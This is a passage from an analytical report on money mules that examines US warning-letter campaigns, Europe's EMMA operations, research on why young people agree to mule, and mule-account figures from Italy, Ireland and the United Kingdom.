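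About $7 million in such cheques went into a single account between March 2020 and July 2023. According to the Department of Justice, the largest depositor put in $1.3 million, and two other defendants deposited about $615,000 and $440,000. Since no one deposited more than $1.3 million, at least four more people must have deposited the rest. KTTN's *Three Californians indicted in St. Louis conspiracy case targeting elderly victims* reports that prosecutors had charged seven people by May 2024.

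A warning letter would have been of little use here, because the people named on these accounts were in Taiwan and might have known nothing about them. To find the students, investigators had to start with a courier and work their way up to the people who paid him.

Other defendants were closer to professional launderers. In Massachusetts, prosecutors charged a man who ran an accounting business and offered his services as a "virtual CFO", or remote finance director. He allegedly opened about 80 bank accounts in the names of 65 companies and moved roughly $35 million for fee-paying clients, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Law Enforcement Disrupts Networks Used to Transfer Fraud Proceeds* (2023). His case counts as one action in the campaign's total, as does each warning letter.

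### Six campaigns, mostly letters

The first four campaigns took place in the autumn. No campaign ended in 2022, the fifth ended in May 2023, and the sixth ended in May 2024.

| Campaign announced | Length | Mules | Letters | Civil or administrative actions | People charged | Money recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | about 400 | – | – | about 10 | – |
| December 2019 | two months | over 600 | over 500 | – | over 30 | – |
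| December 2020 | about two months | about 2,300 | most of the total | over 30 | 35 | – |
| December 2021 | ten weeks | about 4,750 | about 4,670 | 11 | over 30 | nearly $3.7m |
| May 2023 | about three months | over 4,000 | over 4,000 | 12 | over 25 | – |
| May 2024 | several weeks | over 3,000 | about 2,970 | – | over 20 | – |

*Results as the agencies announced them. A dash means that there is no figure. The 2018 figure for charges is an estimate, based on the department's statement that prosecutions tripled in 2019. The 2020 figure includes people arrested but not yet charged.*

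Between 2019 and 2021 the total grew almost eightfold, while the number of people charged stayed just over 30. Warning letters accounted for nearly all the growth. They made up about 83% of the total in 2019, 98% in 2021 and 99% in 2024. Over the same period, the number of people charged per hundred mules fell from about five to less than one.

Letters outnumber criminal cases, probably because a case can take years, whereas an agent can deliver a letter after a single interview. The total therefore mainly measures how many letters the agencies managed to send, and its fall from 4,750 to about 3,000 does not show that mules became scarcer.

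In 2024 the department described all 3,000 cases as action "to stop" money mules, but in most of them the action was a letter, and the total doesn't show how many people stopped. The COPS Office tells police that the "vast majority" of recipients do stop, but gives no figure.

The unit of counting may have changed too, since the 2023 announcement gives the number of "actions" and the others give the number of mules. An agency can take more than one action against the same person. In 2019, for instance, agencies held 550 interviews and served 500 letters among just over 600 mules, so most of the people they interviewed must also have received a letter. Yet the department puts the total for the first five campaigns at more than 12,000 actions, roughly the sum of the yearly counts of mules, so it seems to treat the two units as interchangeable.

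Only the 2021 results include the amount of money recovered. Riley reports in *The Justice Department is ramping up its crackdown on money mules* that it was almost $3.7 million, or about $780 for each of the 4,757 mules. The total is little more than twice what the woman in Westminster allegedly received after her warning. Blaesi-Freed estimates that American mules have handled billions of dollars, although nobody knows the exact amount.

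### How the results compare with Europe's

EMMA 7 and the fourth US campaign, both held in autumn 2021, are the best pair to compare. European police arrested about ten people for every hundred mules identified, while American prosecutors charged fewer than one person for every hundred mules in the US total.

Comparing arrests with charges explains part of this gap, but not all of it. Even if European prosecutors had charged only one in ten of the people arrested, the European rate would still have been higher than the American one.

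The totals also differ because Europe's can include mules whom nobody contacted, while the American total counts only those who received at least a letter or an interview. Counting only the European mules whom police had approached would reduce Europe's total, which would raise its arrest rate and widen the gap with the American rate.

So European police probably arrested a larger share of the mules they found, while American agencies relied far more on warnings. The figures cannot show which side had more mules or which approach stopped more of them. To compare the approaches, both programmes would have to publish how many of the people they dealt with were still moving money a year later. Some people may appear in both totals, since the American agencies timed several campaigns to coincide with EMMA.

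### Why warn someone before charging them

Authorities can usually only warn truly unwitting mules or take no action, because these mules lack the knowledge that a money-laundering charge requires. In its 2024 announcement, the department describes the letters as a way to educate and deter such mules.

Officials also argue that the victim loses the same amount whether or not the mule knows about the fraud. The quickest way to protect the next victim is to get the mule to stop, and if a conversation and a letter can do that, a trial adds little. Warnings are also cheap. Riley quotes a Justice Department official who said that whenever a mule quits, foreign fraudsters must spend time and effort rebuilding. The official thought agencies could make fraud much more expensive this way with fairly little police work.

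Stopping a mule does little to hinder fraudsters if recruiters can easily find a replacement. In 2023 the department went further, saying that disrupting mule networks had reduced the number of fraud victims, but it cited only unspecified investigations.

Warning letters are cheap enough for police to use all year, an advantage not reflected in the campaign totals. In the earlier model, steadily raising the share of mules who leave each month has a far greater effect than an annual sweep. The COPS Office encourages local police to interview and warn any mule they come across. If many departments follow that advice, letters sent outside the campaigns could matter more than those sent during them, but there seems to be no national count of letters sent outside the campaigns.

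The main objection is that a letter barely penalizes a paid accomplice. He loses no money and keeps his accounts, at least until a bank closes them. He already knew the money was stolen, so he learns only that police have noticed him, and he can open an account somewhere else. Prosecution is also fairly unlikely. In the three campaigns from 2021 to 2024, agencies sent about 11,600 letters, and prosecutors charged roughly one person for every 150 letters. Prosecutors charge other mules outside the campaigns, so the real risk is higher, but the department has not published it.

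A warning can also tip off the people running the fraud. In February 2026, prosecutors in Philadelphia charged a Defense Department employee with laundering millions of dollars for fraudsters in Nigeria. He allegedly continued after FBI agents told him the money was stolen (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Pennsylvania, *Department of Defense Employee Indicted for Moonlighting as a Money Mule*). The government also alleges that he gave the fraudsters the identity of an FBI agent (The Washington Times, 2026).

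The department can fairly reply that the letter is a first step and that an accomplice who ignores it loses his best defence. That is a good answer if someone monitors him afterwards. The COPS Office advises police to arrange, "if possible", for an alert if a warned mule resumes. Without an alert, the accomplice is more likely to be convicted if police catch him again, but not much more likely to be caught.

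Prosecution can also lead to people higher up. In Texas, prosecutors charged three couriers who worked for fraudsters posing as government officials. One, linked to almost $7 million in losses, was sentenced to just over eight years in prison. The investigations also led to a fourth man, who was awaiting trial when the Department of Justice (2025) published its account. Prosecutors accuse him of coordinating couriers nationwide and link him to losses of $150 million to $200 million. An interview before a warning letter might produce similar leads, but a courier facing years in prison has a much stronger reason to cooperate.

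### Since May 2024

The department does not appear to have announced a seventh campaign, although two more springs have passed. EMMA's last known round ended in November 2023, within about six months of the last known US campaign. There is no sign that the same decision explains the lack of later rounds in both programmes.

The Department of Justice's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) to Congress on elder fraud has a separate section on the sixth campaign in its enforcement chapter. The next report covers July 2024 to June 2025, which would have included any spring 2025 campaign. Its first 21 pages, which contain nearly all of the enforcement chapter, describe extraditions, joint operations with Indian police and the sentencing of several couriers, but do not mention the initiative. This is fairly strong evidence that no campaign on the earlier scale took place that spring.

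The initiative's own web page has little evidence either way. In February 2026 the Department of Justice's *Money Mule Initiative* still described a campaign held each autumn. The latest result on the page was from 2021, and the campaigns had moved to the spring since then, so the department had evidently not updated it.

The Consumer Protection Branch, which coordinated the campaigns, has closed. The Justice Department decided in 2025 to disband it by 30 September of that year, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Launches New “Enforcement & Affirmative Litigation Branch,” Replacing Consumer Protection Branch* (2025). The new Enforcement & Affirmative Litigation Branch took over much of its consumer protection work. Its criminal cases were to go to the Criminal Division's Fraud Section, where no dedicated unit would handle them. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory warned in *What the Dissolution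 of DOJ's Consumer Protection Branch Means* that this could dilute the expertise and attention such cases receive.

The split could make a future campaign harder to organise. The old branch brought both civil suits and criminal charges, so one office could choose between them, but now two divisions would have to agree. Mule cases may also have become less of a priority. When the Department of Justice (2025) announced the new branch, it named the trade practices of technology companies, defective Chinese goods, gender-transition treatment and sanctuary laws among its concerns, but not money mules or elder fraud.

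The closure does not fully explain the missing campaigns. A 2025 campaign on the usual schedule would have finished months before the branch shut, although the branch's staff may already have been preparing to leave. The FBI and the Postal Inspection Service could still run a campaign with other prosecutors.

US authorities have continued to act against individual mules. In July 2025 a Colorado grand jury brought new charges against a woman accused of moving more than $3.4 million from romance-scam victims into cryptocurrency despite a warning from law enforcement, according to the IRS's *Castle Rock woman charged for conspiracy to commit money laundering* (2025). The FBI's warning to the Defense Department employee also came in 2025, after the last known campaign. Agents were therefore still warning at least some mules, though it is unclear whether anyone was counting the letters.

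## Whether warnings and punishment stop people from acting as mules

Neither the US Justice Department nor the organisers of EMMA seem to have published how many mules move criminal money again after a warning, an arrest or a conviction. That number would be the most direct test of whether these measures work on the people they reach. The Netherlands has one official figure for this, and it is very low, but it is weak evidence.

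### After a warning letter

American agencies sent about 14,000 warning letters in the five campaigns from 2019 to 2024. Court documents show that some people ignore warnings. The woman in Westminster, the Defense Department employee and the woman in Colorado all allegedly carried on after receiving one. But these are only the cases that agents found. A warned mule who moves to another bank and isn't monitored looks the same in the records as one who stopped.

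The COPS Office may well be right that the "vast majority" of recipients stop, but that could be true even if the letters had no effect, because most mules probably stop before long anyway. In the invented example from the first section, where 25% of mules leave each month, well over 90% of the people warned today would stop within a year without a letter.

There is some evidence that real mules also stop quickly. *Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), a study for the British Home Office, surveyed 99 people who said they had moved money for others. The respondents reported 251 separate activities, 36% of them one-off. The researchers also interviewed nine former mules, all of whom had stopped within a month. In some cases the recruiter never got in touch again. One interviewee moved £2,000, received £500 for it and heard nothing more.

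If 90% of warned mules stopped, the warning letters might account for most of that result or none of it. To find out, agencies would have to compare warned mules with similar unwarned ones over the same months.

British police could probably make that comparison from their own records. They serve "cease and desist" notices much like the American letters, and often ask the recipient to sign. Jeffreson and colleagues found that forces use the notices unevenly, depending on whether an operation is promoting them at the time, so mules in areas without such an operation could serve as the comparison group. The officers they interviewed think the notices work well for people who have made only one or a few transfers, but the researchers caution that only a full evaluation could confirm this. Dorset View (2022) reports that one regional police unit issued 119 notices across south-west England, but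 this figure, like the American totals, is a count of letters.

### Young people convicted twice

Dutch courts convicted fewer than five people aged 22 or under in more than one mule case between 2019 and 2023, according to justice minister David van Weel's answers to a member of parliament's questions (Mutluer and Van Weel, *Vragen van het lid Mutluer (GroenLinks-PvdA) aan de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid*, 2024). The courts convicted about 370 people in that age group over those five years, so at most about 1% had a second conviction.

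That result may look better than it is, because most of these people had little time to be convicted again. Nearly two-thirds of the convictions of 18- to 22-year-olds came in 2022 and 2023, and a second conviction counted only if it came by the end of 2023. The figures presumably also leave out anyone who reoffended after turning 23.

A larger problem is that courts convict so few mules. Van Weel cited an estimate that 0.8% of people aged 15 to 25 act as mules, which would be about 17,000 of the little over two million people of that age in the Netherlands. There were about 120 convictions in 2023. If 17,000 is a yearly number, the chance of conviction is below 1% a year. At that rate, even if all 370 had gone straight back to muling, courts would have convicted only about four of them again by the end of 2023. The official figure therefore can't show how many of them stopped.

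The estimate is uncertain because it relies on about 24 people who admitted muling in a survey of about 3,000. They may also have been describing something they did years earlier. If so, fewer people act as mules in any one year than the estimate suggests, and each is more likely to be convicted. The low number of second convictions would then be stronger evidence that most convicted mules stopped. Convicted mules are probably also easier to catch than new ones, which would strengthen that evidence further.

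| Group | People | Follow-up | Known to have carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients of US warning letters, 2019–2024 | about 14,000 | no data | a few court cases |
| Mules identified in nine EMMA rounds | about 49,000 | no data | no figure |
| Recipients of notices in south-west England | 119 | no data | no figure |
| Dutch people aged 22 or under convicted in mule cases, 2019–2023 | about 370 | up to five years, under two for most | fewer than 5, or about 1% |

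*Evidence on repeat muling. The US and Dutch totals are estimates from published yearly figures.*

The available figures don't show whether warning letters work better than arrests, or whether either works better than leaving the mule alone. They also don't show how much a letter shortens a mule's career. Sending thousands of letters would be a very good use of agents' time if the average reduction were two months, but if it were only two days, agents should look for recruiters instead.

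### Losing a bank account

A young Dutch mule is much more likely to lose a bank account than to be convicted. In 2023 Dutch banks permanently dropped 1,812 customers under 25 because of fraud, about 15 for every young person convicted in a mule case. They also dropped 3,455 older customers. The banking association expects most of these cases involved mules, although banks can't always tell who was one.

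Closing an account frightens the mule and also leaves them with no account at that bank to lend a recruiter. But recruiters have adapted. According to Luuk Bekkers's doctoral dissertation, *Recruiting money mules* (2025), Dutch fraud networks now favour online banks, foreign accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. They also use recruits' identity cards to open accounts themselves, so someone who has lost an account at a large bank can still supply a card.

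The penalty may even push some people further into crime, because a person who can't receive wages through a bank might become more dependent on whoever pays in cash. British support workers told Jeffreson and colleagues about a young person who lost access to banking and was then thought to have started working for a drug gang. In another case, criminals stabbed a young man who refused to do more for them. These are second-hand accounts of individual cases, and the worker who described the first one didn't know the full background.

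The Dutch government is trying to help young mules get out. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Bestrijding georganiseerde criminaliteit* (2026), a letter from the justice minister to parliament, describes a scheme in which each participant will have one coordinator, who arranges help with debts and with whatever led the person into muling. The ministry is also talking to banks about account closures and access to a basic account. The scheme is meant for young people whom recruiters manipulated or forced. It excludes deliberate offenders for whom prosecution is more suitable, because otherwise an opportunist could take the fee for muling and then ask for help.

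Four Dutch municipalities finished pilots in late 2025, but the evaluation covers only how they were carried out. New pilots were due to start in April 2026 and finish in summer 2027, and the ministry plans to evaluate their effect. If the evaluators include a comparison group, they could produce the first proper measurement of repeat muling.

### Why people agree

*Cybercrime, money mules and situational crime prevention* (Leukfeldt and Kleemans, 2019) uses the files of 14 Dutch police investigations into phishing and banking malware from 2004 to 2014. Police had questioned 211 mules, of whom 69 refused to talk and 30 claimed to be innocent. The other 112 admitted helping to cash the stolen money, and most gave a reason or excuse.

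Thirty-one said they simply wanted easy money, and 30 said they had believed the transfers were legitimate. Some in the second group described a story that a reasonable person might accept. In one account, a former colleague said he had lost his identity papers, couldn't get a new bank card, and needed somewhere for an uncle in Turkey to send €5,000. The mule also spoke to the "uncle" on the phone.

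For 26 of them, lending out a card was normal in their circle. Fifteen admired the recruiters' cars and clothes, seven had offered their services without being asked, and five said that recruiters had kept pressing them until they gave in. Thirteen blamed the victims, for example for poor security. These categories overlap. Money problems were also common, with 58 of the 112 saying they were in debt and 35 living on benefits.

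People under police questioning have a reason to claim that they were deceived, so the figure of 30 may be too high. Leukfeldt and Kleemans acknowledge that they had to take the statements at face value. But *Recruiting co-offenders for financial cybercrime*, a later Dutch analysis of 15 police investigations, found a similar mixture, with some co-offenders receiving the money they were promised and fraudsters manipulating or possibly threatening others.

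In 13 of the 14 older investigations, the recruiters found mules through people they already knew from school, football or the neighbourhood. In the British survey, a friend, partner or relative had made the request in 80% of the activities, although the "friend" was sometimes someone the mule knew only online. Such requests are harder to refuse, because a person who would ignore a stranger's job offer may feel rude questioning a friend.

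The British figures need some caution because the researchers invited only people who had said they would be willing to move money in invented scenarios. The most common activity was moving money as an unpaid favour, and some of those favours may have been innocent. If so, the survey exaggerates both the role of friends and the share of one-off activities.

### The Instagram experiment

For *Understanding cybercrime involvement* (2022), Bekkers, Moneva and Leukfeldt tested how many young people would respond to a recruiter. They posed as recruiters and bought Instagram advertisements aimed at Dutch users aged 18 to 25 in six municipalities.

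Instagram doesn't let advertisers randomly assign individual users to different advertisements, so the researchers randomly assigned the municipalities' postcodes to six groups. Each group could see one of three advertisements, either in the main feed or in Stories, where posts disappear after 24 hours. All three began "Earn money with your bankcard? Click here!" and differed only in the next line.

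They ran the advertisements for 19 days in December 2021 and asked Instagram to reach as many people as possible. Each user saw an advertisement about once. They repeated the experiment for 19 days in February 2022, but asked Instagram to get as many clicks as possible, and the average user saw an advertisement about four times.

| Second line of the advertisement | Clicked in December | Clicked in February |
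|---|---|---|
| "You will soon have a few thousand" | 0.30% | 2.36% |
| "It is completely legal" | 0.27% | 2.14% |
| "Others did it before you" | 0.16% | 1.63% |
| All versions | 0.25% (136 of 55,160) | 2.04% (770 of 37,803) |

*Share of users reached who clicked, using Instagram's estimates.*

Bekkers and colleagues suggest that repeated requests may persuade people, as they seem to when recruiters approach the same person several times in the street. That is plausible, but the eightfold rise between December and February isn't good evidence for it. The click rate per showing only doubled, from 0.24% to 0.48%, and in February Instagram was also choosing users it expected to click.

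The differences between the three versions are more informative. In both months, the promises of money and of legality each attracted significantly more clicks than the line about other people, but did not differ significantly from each other. Some young people seem to care whether the offer is legal, so telling them that it isn't could put them off. But the researchers didn't test an advertisement without a second line, so it's unclear whether the promise of legality attracted people or the mention of "others" made them suspicious.

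The 906 people who clicked can't all be counted as potential mules. Some may have been curious or wanted to see how the scam worked, and Instagram can't fully exclude fake accounts. The researchers couldn't ask anyone why they had clicked, and the link led to a page that revealed the true purpose, so nobody had the chance to hand over account details. There is also no figure for how many of the same users would have clicked on any advertisement that offered money.

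Many people also hear an offer but don't accept it. In *Money Mules and Cybercrime Involvement Mechanisms*, Bekkers, Van Houten and colleagues surveyed the roughly 3,000 young people on whom the 0.8% estimate is based. Almost 10% had been approached by a recruiter, but under 1% admitted to having been a mule. If they answered honestly, about nine in ten of those approached had not acted as mules.

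That may still be enough for a recruiter. The two sets of advertisements cost a total of about €6,270, or €7 for each person who clicked. If one in a hundred of those people went on to provide an account, a share chosen only for illustration, each new mule would cost about €700 in advertising. That is far less than the roughly €50,000 that passed through the average account in the earlier Spanish case. If new mules cost so little, arresting them one at a time won't make them expensive to replace.

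### What awareness campaigns change

The Instagram experiment was also a small awareness campaign. Bekkers says in the Cyber Security Coalition's *Unmasking the offender* that the page behind the link warned visitors that muling is a crime and that the mule takes the risk for the criminals. The advertisements reached almost 93,000 users at about seven cents per user. But only the 906 who clicked reached the warning, and the researchers didn't test what they learned from it. Bekkers says it is difficult to determine whether the campaign reduced offending.

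Even less is known about how EMMA's #DontBeAMule campaign affects behaviour, as no evaluation seems to exist. It may have stopped many people from answering fake job advertisements, but nobody records when someone deletes a recruiter's message, so a successful campaign can be hard to distinguish from one that had no effect.

Polls show that people still have a lot to learn about muling. In a British poll from March 2024, described by Jeffreson and colleagues, 2,233 people judged whether three invented cases of muling were legal. Only 18% recognised all three as illegal, and only 12% of those aged 16 to 24 did. In the case that would be clearest to anyone who knows about mules, a woman gave an organisation access to her bank account for £5,000 plus commission. Just 37% thought this was illegal, almost the same share as thought it was legal.

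Knowing more about money muling doesn't necessarily stop people from doing it. British police officers told researchers that students seemed less likely to get involved after hearing that the money might come from human trafficking. The officers may be right, but a student's reaction in a lecture is weak evidence of what that student will do six months later if they are short of rent and a friend asks to borrow their bank card.

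In a good test, researchers would show warnings in randomly chosen postcodes, as in the Instagram experiment, and then use bank data to compare how many young people's accounts banks close for fraud there and elsewhere. The test would have to be much bigger than the original experiment. At the estimated rate of 0.8%, a group of 10,000 young people would include about 80 mules. A campaign that prevented a fifth of them would reduce the number to 64, but two groups of that size could easily differ by 16 by chance. With 100,000 people in each group, the expected difference would be 160 mules, which chance alone would be very unlikely to produce.

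### Deceived mules and paid accomplices

Information works best on people who would refuse if they understood the request. One of the British interviewees had made a single transfer for a colleague and said they would never have agreed had they known it was illegal. Another was at the bank on an unrelated matter when staff noticed that a recent transfer, supposedly from a colleague, was in someone else's name. The interviewee confronted the colleague, and there were no further transfers. A poster about criminals might not have helped either interviewee, because neither thought of their colleague as a criminal, but the bank's question about a specific payment gave the second a reason to doubt him.

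Even careful people can miss the signs. One interviewee researched a company before accepting a job and found nothing wrong, because the recruiters had copied a real firm's website. Others became suspicious later but let the recruiter reassure them. In one case, the recruiter added the interviewee to a WhatsApp group of supposed employees, who said they had been doing the job for years.

A paid accomplice already knows roughly what is going on and decides whether the fee is worth the risk. In one of the Dutch police files, a suspect told a friend that a bank card could earn him €800 or €900. Suppose the fee is €900 and the friend thinks that getting caught would cost him the equivalent of €10,000 in repayments, lost banking and a criminal record. On a simple calculation, he should refuse if he thinks the chance of getting caught is above 9%. If he thinks it is 2%, convincing him that it is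 15% would change his mind, but doubling the punishment would not, because he would still accept at any risk below 4.5%.

Bekkers's dissertation found that mules tend to think the risk is low, a belief that campaigns can try to correct. In VU Amsterdam's *How youth become money mules* (2025), he argues that campaigns can help young people see the consequences and how likely they are to be caught.

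It is less clear what chance of being caught a campaign could honestly quote to potential mules. Many mules are never investigated. In the British survey, 30% of self-reported mules said that nothing had happened to them, while 19% had had to pay money back, 13% had lost a bank account and only 3% had been arrested or charged. Van Weel told parliament that police are almost certain to find a mule who used a bank account, but his claim applies only once an investigation has begun. Dutch banks and police go further in the title of a podcast they made, which is that mules always get caught. A teenager whose friends have lent out their cards without trouble will probably not believe this.

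Warning people that they could lose their bank accounts would be more accurate than warning them about prosecution, and perhaps more effective. A British officer said that young people shrug at a criminal record but are horrified to learn that they might not get a contract for a new phone. That is one officer's impression, but it fits the survey, in which mules were about four times as likely to lose an account as to be arrested or charged.

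Warnings and the threat of punishment do little to stop people who are afraid of their recruiter. When one British interviewee tried to stop, the recruiter replied with a picture of the interviewee's passport and address. Another had an abusive partner who made her move money, and she was able to stop only by leaving him. She would have learned from a warning letter that she was committing a crime, but it would not have made stopping any safer.

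### Mules who never talk to police or researchers

Almost everything known about mules comes from people whom police caught or who volunteered to talk, and they may differ a lot from other mules. Leukfeldt and Kleemans found that the networks they studied often used hundreds of mules, but in most investigations police questioned between two and a few dozen. Officers explained that tracing everyone would take too long. Barely half of the mules questioned said anything useful about their motives.

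The British researchers had the same difficulty. They made 159 initial contacts to find nine former mules who were eligible and willing to be interviewed, and all nine had been unwitting. Bank staff told them that unwitting mules tend to answer questions and send screenshots of their conversations, while customers who seem knowingly involved often don't reply.

Warning letters probably look more effective than they are, because the people agents can most easily find, interview and warn are cooperative ones who used accounts in their own names, and they were likely to stop anyway. A professional with a dozen accounts is harder to find and less likely to sign anything. Even if 95% of letter recipients stopped, it would be wrong to expect the same rate among professionals.

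The bias could run in the opposite direction for convictions. Prosecutors may choose the mules who moved the most money or had the closest ties to a network, and those people may be especially likely to reoffend. A high rate of repeat muling among them would then not prove that punishment fails to deter ordinary mules.

Banks could supply some of the missing evidence because they see suspicious accounts whose holders police never question. But after a bank closes a customer's account, it can't tell whether that person has stopped acting as a mule or has opened another account elsewhere.

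## Whether the number of mules fell: Italy, Ireland and the United Kingdom

Even if most mules stop after a warning or an arrest, the total number falls only if recruiters fail to replace them. EMMA's Europe-wide results can't show whether that happened, partly because countries kept joining and leaving. Figures from a single country avoid that problem. In Italy and the United Kingdom, police and banks found more and more mules during the crackdowns. In Ireland, the numbers rose steeply before the banks reported a fall.

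### Italy, 2019 to 2023

Italian police took part in every round from EMMA 5 to EMMA 9 and announced national results each time. Over those four years, the number of mules they identified grew fivefold, or about 51% a year. The number of fraudulent transactions grew sevenfold, or about 64% a year.

| Round | Mules identified | Fraudulent transactions | Transactions per mule | Money saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
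| EMMA 5 (2019) | 170 | 374 | 2.2 | €3.5m recovered |
| EMMA 6 (2020) | 257 | 744 | 2.9 | €3.6m recovered |
| EMMA 7 (2021) | 356 | 922 | 2.6 | €11.5m recovered |
| EMMA 8 (2022) | 653 | 1,340 | 2.1 | about €5.3m prevented |
| EMMA 9 (2023) | 879 | 2,729 | 3.1 | over €6m prevented |

*Italian results as the State Police announced them.*

Each of the five rounds lasted about three months, so longer rounds don't explain the growth. EMMA 8 may even have been slightly shorter than EMMA 7. Polizia di Stato's *EMMA 7* dates the start of the 2021 round to the first days of September, and its *Operazione "Emma 8"* dates the start of the 2022 round to the middle of that month. Yet Italian police identified 83% more mules in 2022.

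Better reporting is a more likely cause. In EMMA 6 and EMMA 7, Italian banks passed information to investigators in real time through OF2CEN, Italy's platform for protecting online banking, according to Polizia di Stato's *Operazione alto impatto della Polizia Postale in 26 paesi*. If more banks joined the platform or learned to use it well, police would have found more mules even if the actual number hadn't risen. But the police haven't published how many banks used it in each round, and they gave the number of officers only for 2019, when 210 took part.

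The money involved did not grow in proportion to the number of cases. Polizia di Stato's *Operazione alto Impatto “EMMA 5” contro i money mules* (2019) reports that the 374 transactions of 2019 were worth more than €10 million. In 2020 the number of transactions doubled, but losses were only about €5 million. If that figure excludes the money recovered, the total was €8.6 million. In 2021 losses jumped to about €19 million. A single large company fraud can shift these totals by millions, so they are a poor guide to the number of mules. Still, twice as many cases involving less money would be consistent with banks starting to catch smaller frauds, or with small online frauds multiplying during the pandemic.

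The Europe-wide total halved between EMMA 7 and EMMA 8 without explanation, but Italy's count nearly doubled and its share of the total rose from 2% to 7%. If mules had become scarce across Europe in 2022, Italy's count would probably have fallen too. The drop more likely came from changes in what other countries counted.

### Ireland's rise and reported fall

Ireland's police, the Gardaí, identified 232 mule accounts and five recruiters during EMMA 5, according to The Irish Times' *Gardaí identify more than 200 'money mule' bank accounts in three months*. That is about 77 accounts a month. In December 2021, the Gardaí reported more than 400 a month, over five times as many, and described the increase as recent and significant (An Garda Síochána, 2021).

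In between, Irish police had opened 200 criminal investigations in EMMA 6, up from three in the 2019 round a year earlier. The 200 investigations led to 71 arrests, according to BreakingNews.ie's *71 arrests made by gardaí as part of worldwide money mule operation*. Ireland, with about five million people, accounted for a sixth of all arrests in EMMA 6. If those arrests deterred other recruits, the effect was too small or too brief to show in the numbers a year later.

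Since 2022 the most regular figures have come from FraudSMART, the fraud-awareness programme of Ireland's banking federation.

| Period | Counted by | Mule accounts or cases | Money moved | Money per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–November 2019 | police | 232 | – | – |
| Late 2021 | police | over 400 a month | – | – |
| January–June 2022 | banks | about 3,000 | over €12m | €2.0m |
| January–June 2023 | banks | over 2,600 | almost €17.5m | €2.9m |
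| July 2021–June 2024 | banks | 8,932 | €44.1m | €1.2m |
| July 2024–June 2025 | banks | – | almost €9.4m | €0.8m |
| Latest 12 months, announced October 2026 | banks | – | over €7m | €0.6m |

*Irish figures as first announced. A dash means that there is no figure. The three-year period overlaps with the two half-years above it.*

BPFI's *Over €12m illegally transferred via money mule accounts in H1 2022* (2022) gives the 2022 figures, and The Irish Times' *More than €7m laundered through money mule accounts in 12 months* (2026) gives the latest one. Taken at face value, the figures show that the amount of money moving through mule accounts each month has fallen by about 80% since early 2023.

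Much of that fall may not be real. Irish Tech News' *Over €44 Million Laundered Through Money Mule Accounts in Last Three Years* gives a total of 8,932 cases and €44.1 million for the three years to June 2024. By the banks' original figures, the first halves of 2022 and 2023 would account for about 5,600 of those cases and €29.5 million of the money. That leaves about €14.6 million for the other 24 months, or €0.6 million a month, the same as in the latest year.

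So either mule activity swung sharply from one half-year to the next, or the banks later revised their early totals downwards. Revision seems more likely, because police were counting more than 400 accounts a month in late 2021, one of the supposedly quiet periods, and BPFI warns in *Almost €9.4m laundered through money mule accounts* (2025) that its members may revise their case numbers.

Even if the early peaks were too high, there was still some decline. Mule money averaged €14.7 million a year over the three years to June 2024, then dropped to €9.4 million and then to a little over €7 million. The Gardaí can reasonably claim part of the credit. Operation Skein, their long-running investigation of an international fraud group, had led to 24 arrests by December 2021 and more than 636 by September 2025, according to Garda Síochána's *Court Appearances* (2025). Police had also specifically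 targeted people who recruited mules. Of the cases covered here, Ireland comes closest to showing sustained police pressure followed by a lower count.

There are good reasons to doubt that the number of mules fell, though. The amount of money may have fallen because banks now block mule accounts sooner, which helps victims but doesn't reduce the number of mules. The banks' figures also cover only FraudSMART's eight members, which include the large traditional banks but not Revolut, the app-based bank popular with young people. In RTÉ's *Thousands of 'money mules' operating in Ireland, gardaí warn*, a convicted mule recalls that the friend who recruited him asked specifically for his Revolut account. If recruiters have moved to such accounts, mule money would have shifted from the banks that report it to those that don't.

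Research suggests this is happening in the UK. *Following the Fraud*, a 2025 study from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, used Lloyds Bank's records of known mules to trace where their money went next. A disproportionate share went to digital banks, payment firms and other newcomers.

Police evidence also points to a large gap in the Irish count. Since 2020 the Gardaí have linked suspects in Operation Skein to the theft and laundering of €94 million. The banks' figures for all mule cases add up to about €53.5 million for the four years to June 2025. The periods differ, and many of the Skein accounts may not count as mule accounts because criminals opened them with false documents. But if the banks' figures were close to complete, a single police operation should not exceed their national total.

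Meanwhile, the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) shows that fraud rose from €141 million in 2024. Criminals don't need an Irish mule for all of this money, because they can spend some of it with stolen cards or send it straight abroad. Even so, it would be odd for the money passing through mules to shrink this much while fraud grew, unless fraudsters had found another route or banks were detecting less of it.

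### British account closures

British figures are much larger. UK financial institutions closed 238,396 accounts in 2025 because they suspected mule activity, according to Черненко (2026), *238 тысяч подозрительных счетов в год*, a report on a Ukrainian news site. *Money Mule Accounts*, a blog post by Outseer, a fraud-detection software vendor, gives earlier figures from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. The largest banks closed 226,957 mule accounts, apparently in 2024, up from 184,935 the year before. If these three figures are comparable, closures rose by 23% and then by 5%.

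Comsure's *FCA report on money is muling* (2025) describes an FCA review in which 25 firms removed 194,084 mules in the 21 months to September 2023. That is about 111,000 a year, far below the count of 184,935, although the two periods probably overlap. The regulator must have asked different firms or used a different definition, so a 5% change between two years could easily come from differences in counting.

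A longer series covers customers whom firms dropped for any kind of financial crime. The FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) reports 45,091 such customers in 2016/17, when EMMA had just begun, and 453,230 in 2024/25. Judging by the closures above, mules could make up about half of the recent total. The number rose most steeply in 2018/19, from 72,699 to 189,801. Financial crime is unlikely to have grown by 160% in one year, and it is more likely that firms changed how hard they looked for suspicious customers or how they reported them.

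The other British series comes from Cifas, a fraud-prevention body that runs the National Fraud Database, where firms can warn each other about customers. Hogan Lovells reports that firms recorded more than 39,000 accounts linked to mules there in 2022. Finextra's *Tackling money mule abuse of the financial sector* describes these as cases with signs of mule behaviour, which is weaker evidence than proof.

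The Cifas number is so much smaller because firms report only some of the mules they remove. According to Macfarlanes' *FCA finds that firms are falling short*, the FCA found that firms reported 37% of them, with individual firms ranging from 6% to 66%. The figures are consistent, since 37% of 111,000 a year is about 41,000.

Mule filings to Cifas fell by 17% in the first half of 2025, mainly because firms filed fewer cases involving people under 30. This is the only drop in the British mule figures, and analysts cited in Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat* caution against taking it as a real decline. Account closures rose over the same year. If firms removed as many mules as before but reported 31% of them instead of 37%, filings would fall by about 17%.

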